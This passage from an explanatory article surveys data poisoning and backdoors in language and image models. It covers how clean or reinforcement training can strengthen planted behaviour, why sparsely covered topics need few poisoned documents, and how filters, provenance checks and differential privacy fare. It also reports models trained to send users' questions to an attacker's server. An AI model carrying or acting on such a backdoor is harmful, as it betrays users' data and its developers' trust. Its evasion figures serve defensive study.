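The clean data usually had to resemble the poison to have an effect. With general instruction data, models gave no German answers and almost no 19th-century ones. In the misalignment experiment, general instruction data had a smaller effect than the original contrast data, with a rate of 9.7%, and mathematics problems had no effect.

More contrast data did not always help. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the German backdoor peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs. With 200,000 clean lists, it peaked at 0% and 2%, perhaps because most batches then contained no poison. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, it peaked between 42% and 62% regardless of the amount of clean data, up to 400,000 lists.

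The regression model has no batches, so it does not predict this decline. It also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any contrast data. The model also leaves out the choice of optimiser, which mattered a great deal. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, although those runs may have trained too little.

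Apart from the digit classifier, all of these experiments fine-tuned small language models on specially constructed data, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Still, their results suggest that the refusals Souly and colleagues included in their fine-tuning data may have helped the backdoor instead of weakening it. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may also find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean data.

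### When clean training rewards the planted behaviour

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor in another way, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to send users' questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean tasks, using an ordinary reward for correct answers.

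The attacker's server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average, so even a rare successful use of the server could be strongly reinforced. Qwen3-8B never used the server in the first 144 steps, but used it almost every time by step 300. Across the experiments, server use rose to 40–98% on the kinds of questions used in training and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

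The initial backdoor had to be strong enough for this to work. When Lai and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on data with a lower share of poison (2%), 600 steps of the same training did not strengthen the behaviour. The attack also depends on the training environment allowing internet access and on the attacker keeping the server running.

### Clean examples that contain the trigger

Corrective data acts on the trigger directly. In the single-weight illustration, the first corrections after 250 poisoned examples have nearly the largest possible effect, because the planted behaviour then has a probability of 96%. With the same step size, about 41 corrective examples bring the weight back to zero and the probability down to 50%.

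Training aimed at the planted behaviour can weaken it about as quickly in a real model. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of simulated safety training greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not remove it completely.

A developer has to know or find the trigger to write corrective data. If the developer guesses a similar but wrong code word, the resulting examples are contrast data, which can help the model tell the real trigger from similar words. This may explain why adversarial training made some of Hubinger and colleagues' models better at recognising their triggers.

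## Why sparsely covered topics are easier to poison

A false claim about a real subject doesn't need a trigger, because any question about the subject can bring it up. But every ordinary document that states the truth about the subject is corrective data, which a backdoor with a rare trigger mostly avoids. The fewer of these documents there are, the fewer false ones it takes to outweigh them.

### True and false documents in competition

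Suppose an attacker wants a language model to give the wrong opening year for a museum. The training data might contain 20 documents with the right year for a village museum, and 20,000 for a famous one. The attacker adds 100 documents giving the same wrong year in each case. If nothing else distinguishes the true documents from the false ones, the probability of the wrong year settles at the false documents' share of the total, as it did for a trigger that also appears in clean data.

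| Museum | True documents | False documents | Probability of the wrong year | False documents needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 20 | 100 | 83% | 20 |
| Famous | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 20,000 |

A model that always gave its most likely answer would always get the village museum wrong and the famous one right.

Counting documents as votes is only a first approximation. Many documents about a subject don't mention the fact in question. If only a third do, as in Kandpal and colleagues' sample, 20 documents might contain about seven statements of the true year. The model may also have learned the true year only weakly, while 100 repetitions of the false year could be enough for it to learn that one well.

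The false documents are also more effective when they agree with each other. If they gave 100 different years, each wrong year would appear once and the right one 20 times. Scattered mistakes on the web are therefore much less of a threat than a coordinated falsehood.

Other factors can favour either answer. The order of training matters because later exposures have had less time to fade. The model may also have learned related facts that fit only the true year, such as who opened the museum, and it will usually have learned more of these about a famous subject. The losing answer may remain in the model, as Davidson and colleagues found, so the output could depend on how the question is worded.

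### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit on how much poison any training method can withstand:

poisoned examples tolerated ≈ N / n, up to a constant factor

N is the size of the training set. For a given prediction, n is the number of randomly drawn clean examples the best possible learner needs to get that prediction right with some fixed probability, such as 75%. Beyond the limit, some attack can make the right answer no more likely than a random guess, whatever the training method. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as add them.

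The informal argument is that if one in every n training examples is poisoned, a random draw of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. The learner needs at least n clean examples, and such a draw is no longer guaranteed to provide them.

A more formal argument compares two possible worlds, one in which the village museum opened in 1913 and one in which it opened in 1931. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. Here it is simply the share of documents that state the opening year. Wang and colleagues prove two results:

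- To tell the worlds apart with a given reliability, a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to 1/δ.
- To make one world's training set look exactly like the other's, an attacker has to change δ × N examples on average.

The next table applies the conjecture to the two museums in a training set of a million documents, on the assumption that a model can learn the year from a single document about the museum.

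| Museum | Documents on it | Draws needed to find one (n) | Poison tolerated (N / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 20 | about 50,000 | about 20 |
| Famous | 20,000 | about 50 | about 20,000 |

The conjecture gives the same answer as counting votes in this simple case, but it also covers facts that are harder to learn. If the learner needed five documents about the village museum instead of one, n would be about 250,000 and the tolerance would fall to about four.

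Wang and colleagues verify the relationship in three artificial problems. In the easiest, the inputs are already sorted into k groups, and the learner only has to match the groups with k labels. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training data defeats any learner. In the hardest, the learner can only memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs, so m replaces k in both figures. In the third, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and an input is easier to poison if it lies almost as close to another class's centre as to its own.

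The conjecture may be too pessimistic about noisy data, because the general argument gives only a minimum for n. Suppose 55% of the documents on a disputed subject give the right answer and 45% give the same wrong one. A majority vote among 100 of them is right about 84% of the time, so n is roughly 100. With 10,000 documents, the conjecture allows on the order of 100 poisoned ones. But the right answer leads by about 1,000, and an attacker who can only add documents needs about that many to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the lead shrinks, so a constant factor can't account for the difference.

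The conjecture also concerns only one prediction at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to cause general damage, since the same poisoned examples may not change many predictions at once. Even if 20 documents can change the answer about any one village museum, 20 may not be enough to change the answers about all of them.

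The conjecture gives an upper limit on the poisoning that the best possible learner could tolerate. Ordinary training may tolerate far less, so a limit that grows with N is compatible with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that a defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A constant number would meet that condition, so such backdoors may be preventable in principle even though standard training doesn't prevent them.

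The two findings also concern different inputs. The conjecture assumes that a larger training set contains proportionally more clean examples of everything, so 20 million documents would include 400 about the village museum. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so enlarging the corpus adds almost nothing to counteract the poison. The same can happen with a real subject if none of the added documents are about it.

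### Evidence from image models

Researchers saw the effect of sparse coverage in image models before they tested it in language models. In 2021, Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation attacks, which need less poison when they target smaller groups. The same year, Carlini and Terzis poisoned models that learn to match pictures with captions. Controlling three of 3 million training pairs could be enough to make a model mislabel one chosen picture, while a backdoor took about 300 pairs.

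*Nightshade* (2023) is a tool meant to discourage developers from training image generators on artists' work without permission. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could change what a generator drew for a chosen prompt, because only a small part of its enormous training set showed any one concept.

Individual inputs also differ in how vulnerable they are. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack meant to make networks give one chosen CIFAR-10 test picture a particular wrong label. The attack altered 1% of the training pictures too slightly for people to notice and left their labels unchanged. Against 100 pictures of aeroplanes, it succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations of picture and wrong label, but in fewer than 40% of trials for another 17%.

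To predict which pictures were vulnerable, Xu and colleagues measured how stably a network classifies a picture when there is no poison:

stability = share of correct predictions over 100 training runs, checked after each of 40 passes through the data

For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 most stable pictures and 94% of the time against the 50 least stable. Stability mattered more when there was less poison. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against stable pictures of dogs and 99% against unstable ones. With 0.1% poison, it succeeded 26% of the time against the stable pictures and 66% against the unstable ones.

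The finished network's confidence in the right label was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed on a picture. In one comparison, that confidence was slightly higher for less stable pictures than for the most stable ones, 99.99% against 99.85%, yet the attack succeeded on 91% of the less stable pictures and 47% of the most stable.

A second measure, poisoning distance, takes the attacker's chosen label into account. It is the smallest step size at which a single gradient step towards the wrong label changes the network's answer. For eight of the ten classes, the wrong label that was easiest to induce had a shorter average distance than the hardest one. Neither measure requires running an attack, so a defender can calculate both in advance.

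Comparing only the most and least stable pictures makes stability look more informative than it usually is. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane pictures, the correlation between stability and attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack, though −0.51 for another. Some attacks on unstable pictures may also have needed no poison, because the clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong label. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from their analysis of poisoning distance.

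Stability is also only an indirect measure of coverage, since predictions may be unstable because few training pictures resemble the input or because the input is ambiguous. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, stability and vulnerability were not consistently linked, and in some tests the least stable pictures were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues think that 500 training pictures per class were too few for predictions to settle. If so, stability is least reliable as a measure where data are scarce, which is where a warning of vulnerability would be most useful.

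### Altering one fact in a language model

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared well-known and obscure subjects directly. They chose ten pairs of subjects from the same fields, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to which was which. For each subject they took true texts and changed a single date, place or name, always in the same way. They reworded the texts, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. Their measure of damage was:

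damage = error rate on the altered fact after poisoning − error rate before

After 200 poisoned examples, the error rate had risen by 34.9 percentage points for well-known subjects and 53.6 for obscure ones, a difference of 18.7 points. The paper's abstract lists the damage as 54.6% greater for obscure subjects, which appears to be a relative figure, because 53.6 is about 54% more than 34.9.

The model had learned the true facts in pretraining, so the new false examples had to override what it already knew. The same gap appeared when Peng and colleagues mixed in 49 or 99 clean examples for every poisoned one. But the clean examples were general Wikipedia text, which probably contained little that contradicted the altered facts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that weak prior knowledge is easier to overwrite, but it did not test how many true documents are needed to protect a fact.

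Consistency made the poison more effective. Peng and colleagues compared it with texts that had random errors in several places, and with texts that had the targeted error surrounded by other errors. With 99 clean examples per poisoned one, the consistent version did 33% and 25% more damage to well-known subjects, and 65% and 53% more to obscure ones. They explain this with a simplified model of how a network stores facts, in which each training example changes the answer by:

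change in answer ∝ false answer − current answer

False examples have more effect when they all give the same answer. If 100 documents agree on one wrong year for the museum, the changes they make to the network's weights all point the same way and add up, but if the wrong years differ at random, the changes largely cancel out.

Peng and colleagues suggest that well-known subjects are more resistant because frequent training stores a fact redundantly, in many parts of the network, and ties it to related facts that help the model recall it. Their evidence for redundancy is indirect and comes from comparing models of different sizes. After 200 poisoned examples, smaller models suffered 37% more damage than larger ones on well-known subjects and 64% more on obscure ones. Compressed models, made by removing parameters or training a smaller copy, suffered 18% and 26% more than the originals. Links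 between facts can also make a well-known subject more vulnerable, because poisoning related subjects together increased the damage.

Larger models were harder to poison in this study, which is the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found. The difference in tasks may explain this, because here the poison had to replace a specific fact, which a larger model probably knew better before the poisoning.

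The damage barely showed up on general tests. After training on 250 poisoned examples about well-known subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model's error rate on the altered facts rose by more than 23 percentage points, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 67.1%.

### Medical misinformation

Medical topics range from common to very rare in training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts the medical terms in *The Pile*, a widely used training dataset, in its supplement. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

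In that study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the dataset's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but matched clean models on the standard tests for medical language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes details of one experiment, in which 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, a million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The prompts were adversarial, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient's question would produce a harmful answer.

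Poisoned text makes up a larger share of the text on its subject than of the whole dataset. If vaccines made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens, the million false tokens would be about 1% of the text on vaccines. If only 100,000 tokens were about a particular medication, a million false tokens about it would outnumber them ten to one.

### How false text could reach the training data

These experiments put poison straight into the training set, but an outsider has to get it past a web crawler and the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often poisoned comments on other people's web pages would get through. The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters of one open training dataset.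 They didn't post anything on live sites or trace any real propaganda.

They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. Of the comments they replaced, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 15,000 attempts to match the 20 true documents about the village museum, and about 15 million to match the 20,000 about the famous one. The 0.13% is an average over all pages, most of which have no comments, and the rate among pages with comments is about 4%.

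The estimate is uncertain because websites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters. The paper also estimates that placing 250 comments, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take about 190,000 attempts. But those documents were far longer than the comments, which averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text.

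Whether poison survived depended on its route and type. Poison in automated advertisements did not get through because the plain text that crawlers collect leaves out the ads' content. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to cause nonsense or repeated instructions, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. A false claim about an obscure subject reads like ordinary information, so a rewriting model is less likely to remove it.

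To measure the effect on models, the researchers pretrained five small ones on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's choice than clean models did.

| Parameters | Poison share | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
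|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest share of poisoned data, the effect after pretraining was almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the biggest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so it saw 20 times as much poison. The number of poisoned examples may explain the larger effect better than model size does.

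Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The remaining 2 or 3 points could be chance, since the test used only 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies. Hu and colleagues' backdoors, in contrast, were stronger in larger models after post-training. The triggers for those backdoors rarely or never appeared in the clean training data.

The companies in this experiment were all well known, and the result might be different for subjects with little competing text. The researchers expect languages with little text online to be more vulnerable, because an attacker could write a larger share of the available text, but they did not test this.

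### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) with obvious jokes, such as thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were treating the condition as real by April 2024.

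An invented term is the extreme case of sparse coverage, because no document contradicts it. The symptoms attributed to bixonimania, an invented disease, however, have many well-documented causes. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

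At least the earliest answers probably came from live web search, judging by the dates, although news coverage often presents the case as poisoned training data. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's statement to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post and before the first preprint, which appeared on 26 April. Developers normally take months to collect data, train a model and release it, while a chatbot connected to a search engine can find a new page within days.

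Training could have contributed to later answers. Osmanovic Thunström credits Common Crawl, but she also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet, and she reports no test that distinguishes the effect of training from that of web search. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes a failure to filter and verify health data, which could apply to either. A researcher could test this by switching off web search and comparing models whose training data ended before the posts appeared with models whose training data ended afterward. If only the later models recognised the name, training would be the likely cause.

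Sparse coverage also makes search vulnerable, since a query for an invented term returns only pages that repeat the invention. Other publications can then repeat it too. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave search engines and future training sets a more credible source until the journal retracted the article in March 2026.

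## Defences against rare poison and their cost to rare legitimate data

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training, limit how much any one document can change the model, or look for planted behaviour in the finished model. The first two also affect legitimate documents about obscure subjects, because a village museum's few pages can be as rare in the training data as an attacker's.

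### Filtering and deduplication

Suppose a backdoor works with 250 poisoned documents and fails with fewer. To stop it, a filter has to catch more than this share of the poison:

1 − (documents needed ÷ documents planted)

The middle column of the table applies this formula. It may be too lenient, because Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but tested no counts between 100 and 250. The last column therefore gives the share a filter must catch to leave no more than 100.

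| Poisoned documents planted | To leave fewer than 250 | To leave no more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 75% | at least 90% |
| 10,000 | more than 97.5% | at least 99% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.75% | at least 99.9% |

If a filter catches 97.5% of poisoned documents, an attacker must place 40 times as many to get the same number into the training data. This is a serious obstacle if each document takes effort to place, but a much smaller one if software can post thousands of them.

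Filters also remove good documents by mistake. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate removes about ten million good ones. If the same filter catches 9,750 of 10,000 poisoned documents, only about one in a thousand documents it flags is poisoned, so checking them by hand is impractical.

Losing 1% of documents at random would do little harm. A village museum described in only 20 documents would have an 18% chance of losing at least one. But many filters look for unusual text, so the documents they remove by mistake are likely to be rare ones. If a filter wrongly removed ten million documents from a corpus of one billion, and all of them came from the rarest 5%, that part of the corpus would lose a fifth of its documents.

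The same applies to quality filters. A filter that scores pages by how closely they resemble edited English will probably reject a larger share of legitimate text in dialect than in standard English. The average false-alarm rate hides this difference, so a developer has to measure the rate separately for each dialect and subject. Real filters can also reject much more than 1% of text. The filters that passed only 5.5% of planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* probably reject many legitimate comments too.

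Deduplication reduces each group of identical or nearly identical documents to a single copy, so it works well against an attacker who posts the same page 250 times. It is much less effective against a backdoor whose documents share only a trigger and a behaviour.

Deduplication can remove much of an obscure subject's coverage. If 12 of the village museum's 20 documents are copies of one press release, nine documents remain. The 11 removed copies had some value, because identical copies helped Chang and colleagues' models about as much as paraphrases did. The famous museum may lose thousands of copies and still have more than enough documents.

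### Why poison can look like ordinary data

A filter can tell poison from legitimate data only by assuming some difference between them, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can try to violate that assumption.

Some defences remove outliers in the network's internal representation, on the assumption that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones there. Others assume that the trigger has a certain size or shape, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the network's performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues describe an attack that can evade all of these defences, in which the attacker adds realistic hats to correctly labelled images of cats. In long-tailed data, many legitimate examples are also outliers, so removing outliers discards them too.

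They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which each added example changes the model's output most. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10.
2. For every picture, fit a formula that predicts how well a network classifies it from which training pictures that network saw.
3. Search for groups of pictures that strongly improve the network's results on each other.
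4. Remove the 10% of pictures that turn up most often in these groups, then train a new network on the rest.

In one attack, 1.5% of the training pictures carried a trigger and a wrong label. The poisoned network classified 20% of triggered test pictures correctly, and the new network classified 85% correctly. Three methods that remove outliers left accuracy on these pictures between 20% and 31%. Across eight attacks, the detector brought accuracy on triggered pictures to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

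The detector removed 5,000 pictures, or 10% of CIFAR-10. That attack poisoned only 750 pictures, so at least 4,250 of those removed were legitimate. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so the experiments give little evidence of how the detector would affect a rare class. A rare dog breed is also a strong feature by this measure, so the detector could mistake it for a backdoor.

The assumption can also fail when there is too much poison. Another attack poisoned 5% of the pictures, so a random half of the dataset contained enough of them to plant the backdoor fully. Adding more poisoned pictures made no difference, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. The detector worked only after the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half.

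A method by Jin and colleagues is based on the assumption that poison does not help with clean examples. It did slightly better than the strongest-feature detector against six of the eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But when 10% of the pictures carried a trigger with correct labels, accuracy on triggered pictures was only 71% with this method, compared with 85% with the detector. The better defence depends on the attack, which the defender does not know in advance.

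### Poison that inspection misses

Poison in a language model's training data can be hard to find even for someone who knows exactly how the attacker made it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or that another model flagged as showing any fondness for it. The remaining answers looked ordinary, but models fine-tuned on them began to name the target as their favourite.

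A word-frequency test and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. On the new poison, neither caught more than 6%, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. That is no better than chance, because the two defences flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on data from another company's model, Gemma 3. In the control, the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples.

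| Model and target | Control | Fully informed judge | Rewording every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |

Rewording cut the effect by more than half in the last two rows, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. They also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison for all four targets, samples that no actual defender would have. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34–56% for the other three targets. The researchers admit in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that they cannot identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

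Rewording works better against some related attacks. In ordinary subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from unrelated text. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teacher models mostly suppressed this effect.

These experiments are weak evidence about rare poison, because every example in the main datasets was poisoned and the attack's success depended on the poison's share. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested much rarer poison. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for either would have found nothing. Dataset owners can also use the technique legitimately, to test whether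 a model has trained on their data.

Inspection can recover more when the defender has clean data for comparison. The follow-up *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the poisoned and clean datasets from the *Phantom Transfer* experiments. Its method, GradDiff, identified the poisoned trait without the defender specifying what to look for. *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary, gives examples of the labels GradDiff produced, such as British spelling for the United Kingdom and devotional language for Catholicism.

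The follow-up also tested training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. According to Barlark, there were 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart. Replacing the 1% that one attribution method ranked as most important cut the rate at which the model mentioned the target from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% cut it only to 61%. A defender who could do this would need to change about 40 answers, with almost no harm to the rest of the data. But the defender would need to know the trait and have clean counterparts, and according to the summary, early tests in more realistic settings failed.

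Replacing an answer can also work where deleting it does not. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had learned in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, getting the answers from a different teacher model removed the trait, while dropping the prompts did not. Replacement should also harm learning about rare subjects less than deletion does, because the questions about them stay in the training data. However, the new answers may be poor if the new teacher knows little about an obscure subject.

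Even a thorough inspection of one dataset can miss a backdoor that appears only after mixing with clean data, as Clarke and colleagues showed.

### Provenance

A document's origin may reveal that it is poison even when its content does not. Provenance controls record where data came from, who supplied it and whether anyone has altered it since. They matter for models as well as datasets, because many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

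A developer who knows where documents come from can limit how many each source contributes, instead of judging documents one by one. If no unverified website can contribute more than ten documents, an attacker who needs 250 must place them on at least 25 websites, whether their own or other people's. A large encyclopaedia or newspaper can avoid the limit by being verified.

Restricting training data to trusted sources can exclude small, legitimate ones. A village museum's website may be the only place that describes its collection, but it is less likely than a newspaper to have a verified identity or a long record. A strict list of trusted sources would exclude it, while a loose one would admit a similar site set up by an attacker. Trusted sources can also be wrong. For example, a journal article cited the invented disease bixonimania.

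### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the result of training, whatever the example contains. It was originally designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that it also gives a guarantee against poisoning.

Take two training sets that differ in one example, and any property that the trained model might have, such as containing a certain backdoor. Training is ε-differentially private if:

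P(property, with one training set) ≤ exp(ε) × P(property, with the other)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, adding one poisoned example can multiply the chance of a backdoor by at most exp(0.1), or about 1.11.

Each further poisoned example can multiply the chance of producing the backdoor by up to the same factor, so k examples can multiply it by at most exp(k × ε). The table assumes that ε is 0.1 and that training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor.

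| Poisoned examples | exp(k × ε) | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 250 | 72 billion | 100% (no protection) |

For 250 examples the limit is exp(25), which is too large to rule anything out. Guaranteeing that they could not raise the chance above 50% would require an ε of about 0.05 or lower. At ε = 3, which researchers often treat as a usable level, five poisoned examples are enough to make the guarantee useless. Practical training methods also add a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side, which further weakens the protection for groups.

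An attack can fail even when the guarantee is empty. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks on simple differentially private learners did less damage than the theory allows. The learners might be harder to poison than the theory suggests, or a better attack might do as much damage as the theory allows. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that differential privacy, at noise levels that keep a language model useful, did not stop an attack that makes the model memorise private records.

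#### Clipping and noise

The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes gradient descent in two ways. It first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

It then adds random noise to the average of the clipped gradients before updating the parameters. Clipping hardly affects examples that the model already predicts well, because their gradients are short. A rare example that the model predicts badly may have a gradient ten times as long as C, in which case clipping removes 90% of its effect.

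The noise also harms rare patterns more than common ones. Suppose the noise at each step, in any one direction, is about as large as the most one example can contribute. Over 10,000 steps, the random pushes partly cancel, and their total is about √10,000 = 100 times that maximum contribution. The next table compares this total with the combined push from patterns of different rarity, assuming that all examples of a pattern push in the same direction and that nothing later undoes the effect.

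| Pattern | Appearances | Push compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the village museum | 5 | 0.05 times |
| Backdoor | 250 | 2.5 times |
| Fact about the famous museum | 20,000 | 200 times |

In this illustration, the noise prevents the model from learning the rare fact but not the backdoor. More noise could block the backdoor too, but it would also prevent the model from learning legitimate facts that appear a few hundred times. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to stopping attacks that use a handful of examples than attacks that use hundreds.

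In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that a simple two-layer network trained with differential privacy has significantly higher test error on long-tailed examples than on the data as a whole. In their model, each example has a feature shared by its class and details of its own, and the network can classify long-tailed examples only if it has memorised such details. Its memory of an example's details grows in proportion to how badly it still predicts that example, but the clipping used in private training scales down this growth and the added noise disrupts it.

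#### Accuracy on rare groups

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that, in practice, differentially private training reduces accuracy much more for minority classes than for majority ones. They were the first to demonstrate this, according to Zhang, Xie and colleagues.

Hu, Pang and colleagues, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, tested a more extreme case, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 500 times as many pictures as the smallest. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 3, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all but a few of the largest classes.

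Starting from a model pretrained on a large, general collection of images solved most of this problem. In one comparison, fine-tuning such a model with DP-SGD at the same ε raised test accuracy from 0% to 93%. The model already had useful features for rare classes, so it needed to learn less from the few examples available. However, the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, not any poison in the original collection.

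Rare examples also remained easier to detect in the trained model. The test for whether a picture had been in the training set wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen pictures. The next table shows the share of training pictures the test identified.

| Training method | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 1% | 100% |
| DP-SGD from scratch | 0.13% | 12.6% |
| DP-SGD, starting from a pretrained model | 0.1% | 25% |

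DP-SGD reduced the trace that rare pictures left in the model, but they still left a larger trace than common ones. Although the experiment measured privacy rather than poisoning, it suggests that each rare example still influenced the model more than each common one did.

A developer could also apply the guarantee to sources instead of documents. If the method clips the combined contribution of each website, 250 poisoned documents from one site count as a single example. An attacker could respond by using more websites. A legitimate site that is the main source on an obscure subject would also have less influence.

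### Partitioning the data and voting

Another way to limit each example's influence is to split the training data among many models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Ask all k models to label a new input, and give the label with the most votes.

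An inserted example ends up in one part, so it can change only one model's vote. That can take one vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The answer therefore cannot change if:

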